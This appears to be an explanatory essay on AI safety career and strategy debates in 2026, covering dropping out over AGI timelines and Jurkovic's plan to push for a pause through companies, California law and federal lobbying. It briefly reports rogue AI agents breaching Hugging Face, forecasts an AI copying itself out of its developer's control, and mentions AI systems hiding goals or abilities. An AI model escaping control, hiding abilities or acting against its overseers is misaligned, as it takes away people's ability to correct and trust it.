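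In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student in Europe expected AGI by graduation and was thinking of leaving university for a manual trade and enjoying the next few years. Someone who had left a master's degree because of AI advised against it. They argued that AGI might arrive much later than the student expected, and that an AI able to do all office work might also threaten trades, for example by guiding unqualified workers through augmented-reality goggles. They didn't regret their own decision, but they already had a bachelor's degree and hadn't left to improve their own life. They also worried that people who dropped out over *AI 2027* and later regretted it would make the AI safety community look like a cult.

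Another commenter thought leaving could make sense, but only for an opportunity the student would be happy with. This is the same rule as Jurkovic's, applied to a different goal. Jurkovic was advising people who want to reduce the risk from AI, and for them a safety job justifies some personal risk. The mathematics student mainly wanted a good life, so it matters more that the degree would be useful if AI develops more slowly.

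Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also thinks students like this one should be slow to switch to a trade. In an interview recorded in May 2026, Todd said the pay gap between office jobs and plumbing is still so wide that it might take a long time to close, even if AI narrows it. He thought it would make more sense to look for office work that is hard to automate, such as work that depends on social skills or management. Only someone already undecided between college and a trade has, in his view, a stronger reason than before to choose the trade.

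Todd more broadly advised considering several timelines. The interview covers three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and Todd argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. A senior government official can influence AI policy now, while a new graduate may have far more influence after building skills for some years. Todd also thought that people without an AI background could move into many policy, communications and operations roles within a couple of months. If so, many students could prepare during a summer break, which removes much of the reason to drop out for solo study.

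A first-year student put numbers on the same trade-off in an online post. In their example, rushing into safety research achieves 5 units of good if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while staying in school achieves 0 if they are short and 50 if they are medium. Staying in school is then better unless the chance of short timelines is above about 91%. This threshold depends heavily on the 50, which is an invented number. If it were 10, the threshold would fall to about 62%, and someone with Jurkovic's forecasts might reasonably leave.

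## Autumn 2026: working for a slowdown within a year

In 2025 Jurkovic advised students not to leave college until they had something better to do. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most nontechnical people already working in AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and that they should probably work for a pause or a drastic slowdown of AI development instead. The post came out on 13 November, eight days after METR's report on Anthropic.

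The deadline follows from two forecasts. Jurkovic's median for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. But they expect AI to take over and speed up much of AI research during 2027. Once that is under way, developers may have little time to notice that a system is unsafe and fix it. If the leading company hasn't solved alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) by then, a slowdown would need to start before the process gets out of control. Six to twelve months from the post is May to November 2027.

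Jurkovic claims this only for a "substantial share" of the futures in which the company fails to solve alignment in time. That is enough to make the next year important, but it doesn't show that a campaign could succeed that quickly.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has a similar timeframe in mind, though he wasn't replying to Jurkovic. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

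### Persuading the companies

The first of Jurkovic's three paths for nontechnical people is lab advocacy, which means persuading AGI companies to pause or slow down without government involvement. It may be the fastest path, because a company can stop a training run without waiting for legislation.

Many employees already want some kind of slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They addressed it to Washington, though, and someone can want a rule for every company without wanting their own employer to stop first. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September was closer to Jurkovic's idea. Its signatories asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, and said this shouldn't replace government action.

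In 2024 Jurkovic thought that outsiders without money, reputation or expertise would have little leverage. Lab advocacy doesn't remove that problem. People whom company staff already know and trust are probably best placed to do it, so a newcomer may be more useful helping them than approaching a company alone.

### Should careful companies keep racing?

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, argued against a related strategy in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". An employee following it would quit a company that is recklessly building dangerous AI and warn the world, and a company following it would halt development even if rivals continued. The essay predates Jurkovic's post, since Mowshowitz (2026) was criticising the essay by 2 November in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

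Alexander doesn't oppose pauses in general. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the companies most concerned about alignment arrange among themselves. Jurkovic's lab advocacy could aim for that second outcome.

They disagree about what to do if no agreement comes. Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", which Vitalik (2026) describes and argues against in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they can, to get as far ahead as possible. They would then use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

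There is a real case for saving a pause until later. Suppose a careful company is four months ahead. If it stops alone for three months now, it will have a one-month lead when its systems become most dangerous, which is also when safety researchers could learn the most from studying them. Vitalik objects that this plan is equivalent to an openly nationalistic race, since in both cases people decide they are the good guys and accelerate. The plan also requires the company to recognise the right moment to stop, and then to do so after a long period of rewarding speed.

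Jurkovic sees pausing as a loose set of actions, most of which get easier once there is a precedent, rather than something a company can do only once and has to save until dangerously late. They therefore think companies should practise small slowdowns now and show one another that they have kept their word. This argument is persuasive about the skills a pause requires, but practice still uses up some of a company's lead if its rivals don't join in.

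The downside can be small if the pause is short. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends this kind of pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to Alexander. In the version he favours, a company stops training more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and product work. If others don't follow, it starts training again.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause is worth 10 if rivals join and that a company loses 10 if it stops alone for good. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance that rivals join is above 50%. If the company would soon resume and lose only 1, a chance above about 9% is enough. Alexander's objection is therefore much stronger against an indefinite halt than against a trial pause.

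Irving also disputes that companies would be more willing to agree to pause on condition that others do. Such a promise commits them to acting on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies rarely do.

### A law in California

Jurkovic's second path is to lobby California for a law or executive order imposing a pause or aggressive pacing. They said only about 15 people were doing this full-time, which surprised Felix Moses, who was already somewhat involved in state politics. If that figure is right, one more full-time person would increase the effort by nearly 7%.

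Four days after Jurkovic's post, Moses (2026) published *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, which names only two organisations that focus on extreme risks and actively shape state policy, Encode and Fathom. Moses thought there must be more. According to 80,000 Hours, Encode has helped pass AI safety laws in both California and New York. This suggests that a small group can help pass laws, but Encode's founder has been doing this work for about six years.

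None of the existing laws that Moses reviewed would slow AI development. SB 53 makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. SB 813 creates government-approved auditors, but no company has to use them. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors in 2029.

The calendar is the bigger obstacle. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would start in January 2028, about when Jurkovic expects superintelligence. Moses lists faster routes, including these:

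| Route | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency clause | Two thirds of each house | Needs 54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators |
| Budget vehicle | A place in the state's budget legislation | Legislators must pass the budget by mid-June, so supporters have about six months |
| Executive order | The governor's signature | Can direct state agencies but can't create powers the governor lacks |

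Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI on 18 September. It told agencies to speed up the audit laws and to recommend policies by 16 November on matters such as mandatory independent checks, embedded auditors and kill switches. Even this fast route took two months to produce recommendations. Newsom is about to leave office, and on the day of the order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither candidate to succeed him had committed to firm AI safety policies. Moses hopes the winner, Xavier Becerra, will sign a kill-switch law.

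Moses gives high priority to binding safety requirements, partly because companies might support a well-written law. A commenter called Raemon wasn't very interested in them, because Raemon expects the next few AI systems to be safe enough in themselves to pass the required tests. Raemon thinks the danger comes from the much faster progress these systems make possible, so the state needs to slow down training, and safety requirements would be more of a minor obstacle.

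Raemon's point matters for anyone choosing a campaign, because a bill can be popular and pass easily yet do nothing about the problem Jurkovic describes. Some legislators are now proposing bills that come closer to addressing it. On 7 December, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium could meet Jurkovic's deadline only by one of the faster routes.

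Another commenter warned that companies could escape a pause they disagreed with by moving their headquarters or employees to another state, or by refusing to serve Californians. Jurkovic replied that leaving would probably slow a company down anyway. If its employees suddenly couldn't do AI research in California, it could lose months of progress and many of its staff. He added that withdrawing its models from the state would look terrible and cut off a substantial share of its customers.

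The reply works better for a one-year goal than for a longer pause, since a delay of several months is much of what Jurkovic wants, but a company can return to full speed once it has moved. Companies could also threaten to leave in order to stop the law from passing. And if only companies in California slow down, their rivals elsewhere catch up, which is what Alexander worries about.

Jurkovic has also suggested slowing training by blocking new data centres, though they said this wasn't quite their area of expertise. They cited an estimate from Claude that 50% to 70% of the computing power in today's frontier training runs came online in the past 12 months. That would mean capacity has grown to between 2 and 3.3 times its level a year earlier, so a freeze would remove a lot of expected growth. But most of the data centres due to open by November 2027 are already under construction, and stopping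 those is harder than refusing permission for new ones.

### Washington, after a disaster

The third path is federal lobbying. Jurkovic recommends asking Congress or the Trump administration for a pause if, within six months, there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes that incident as a breach by rogue OpenAI agents.

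How likely is that? Jurkovic has published forecasts for the period up to 1 July 2027, and gives a 50% chance that another company will lose days of work defending itself against AI agents. That would be a repeat, though, and the federal path requires something much worse. Three of the other forecasts might qualify:

- a cyberattack that does more than $100 billion of damage, ten times as much as the 2017 NotPetya attack (10%)
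- an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control and that safety researchers can't be sure the company has fully deleted (25% × 50% = 12.5%)
- a power cut of more than a day that affects over 10 million people in a country not at war (5%)

The chance that at least one happens is between 12.5%, if they tend to happen together, and 27.5%, if they never do. This range is rough, because AI might not cause the cyberattack or the power cut, and some other disaster might count instead. It still suggests that someone who prepares only for the federal path will probably not get to use it in time.

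The preparation would be valuable if the disaster happened. Jurkovic expects sudden waves of pressure after major incidents, and thinks their effect will depend on what people ask for. Companies already have requests ready. OpenAI, for example, wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules, with independent assessments and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. Those measures could help with a pause, but OpenAI isn't asking for one.

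### What technical people should do

Jurkovic gives technical people outside the AI companies two main jobs. One is to measure what a pause agreement would have to limit: how fast AI is progressing, how much AI research AI systems do themselves, and how companies divide their computing power. For example, if a company promises to move half of its computing power from training to safety work, somebody has to be able to check that it has done so.

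The other job is to find evidence of danger. Jurkovic wants assessors to work inside the companies and investigate incidents, signs that AI systems have goals their developers didn't intend, ways people could lose control of the systems, and abilities the systems hide. Company staff can help by giving assessors all the access and time they need.

METR, where Jurkovic works, does this kind of assessment, and its report on Anthropic measured both the pace of progress and AI's contribution to it. Jurkovic therefore knows the work well but has an obvious reason to rate it highly. Much is still missing, since Anthropic removed material from the report that a rival would want to see when deciding whether to stay in a pause.

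Jurkovic said that technology for checking whether a chip is only running a finished model, not training a new one, matters most for extending a pause from the United States to the rest of the world. For a pause within the United States, they think it would mostly be enough for outside evaluators to get kinds of access that companies have granted before. This makes a US pause look much more achievable within a year, as long as the companies cooperate.

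Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment and control, especially of the first AI systems that do research, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. This work includes getting companies to sacrifice more for safety, such as by giving it more computing power or keeping models' written reasoning readable. In 2024, Jurkovic had called finding safe ways to hand research to AI agents humanity's main priority. By 2026 it had become a fallback, though it is the part of the advice that would help most if Alexander is right that the race may not stop.

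### Moving, recruiting and the last project

Jurkovic suggests treating 2027 and 2028 in the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington as a long work trip, which fits this plan. Jurkovic thinks there may be days or weeks when a small number of people decide how the main US companies slow down, and that a few people with a concrete proposal could have immense influence. Those people will probably be nearby and already know one another.

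Jurkovic makes exceptions for people who would rather wait for clearer timing or spend their last months with family, and for anyone who dislikes both places so much that their work suffers. But Jurkovic finds a dislike that strong hard to imagine and thinks most people could find ways around it.

Waiting for clearer timing is riskier than it was. Someone who waits could arrive after the period in which Jurkovic thinks a pause has to start, and would still need time to meet people. The second path also leads to a different city, Sacramento, where California's legislature meets.

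Jurkovic advises researchers to treat each project of several months as probably one of their last before automation, and that advice is now more pressing. Someone who starts a six-month project in December 2026 will finish in June 2027 and may have time for one more before the window ends. This favours questions whose answers a company or assessor could use immediately.

Jurkovic also thinks this is an especially good time to contact smart friends outside the field, one at a time, and encourage them to switch to AI safety. Reaching out takes very little effort. But a friend who needs a year of technical training would be ready too late to help with this plan, so it makes most sense to start with people who can already lobby, organise, write or run an organisation.

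### Public pressure and a school strike

Grassroots campaigning (organising members of the public) isn't one of Jurkovic's three paths. Vael Gates, who used to do it full-time and founded the group Humans in Control, made the case for it on 25 November in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), without presenting it as a reply to Jurkovic. Gates agrees that the time left to slow AI down is probably short and that too few people are acting on it. Gates thinks grassroots work is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Groups that are always short of money also learn to plan small and may hesitate when they could achieve a lot.

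Gates says new money would be useful within weeks rather than months, because moving money, turning it into results and building a campaign all take time. The same delays make expanding an existing group a better bet than starting a new one, which might not be ready by November 2027. Jurkovic similarly advised someone considering advocacy to talk to the leaders of groups such as QuitGPT and Stop the AI Race.

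A campaign may not need to change many minds. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Politicians especially fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about. If Wiblin is right, public campaigns would make all three of Jurkovic's paths easier, particularly the federal one after an incident.

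Jurkovic has proposed one public campaign, for people too young to have a career. *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027* (Jurkovic, 2026) describes an indefinite school strike for an AI pause. The student would sit outside an important government building during school hours and ask, on a sign, what an education is for if AI may kill them or automate every job. They would hand out flyers, talk to passers-by and the media, and welcome other students. To avoid looking like a lazy teenager who wants to skip school, they would stay off games and social media and read paperbacks about AI risk.

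The obvious model for the strike is Greta Thunberg's climate protest, which began with one pupil in August 2018 and drew more than a million people the following March. Growth that fast would fit Jurkovic's deadline, but most protests by one person stay small.

Jurkovic would first think about the harm to their education, "because timelines might be long after all", and would talk to their parents before starting, ideally winning them over. If an indefinite strike wasn't realistic, they might organise walk-outs in which a whole class leaves at a set time. Each student would miss only an hour or two, so a walk-out is a much safer way to find out whether anyone else will join. Jurkovic said the strike was only the first idea that came to mind, and that making videos might reach far more people.
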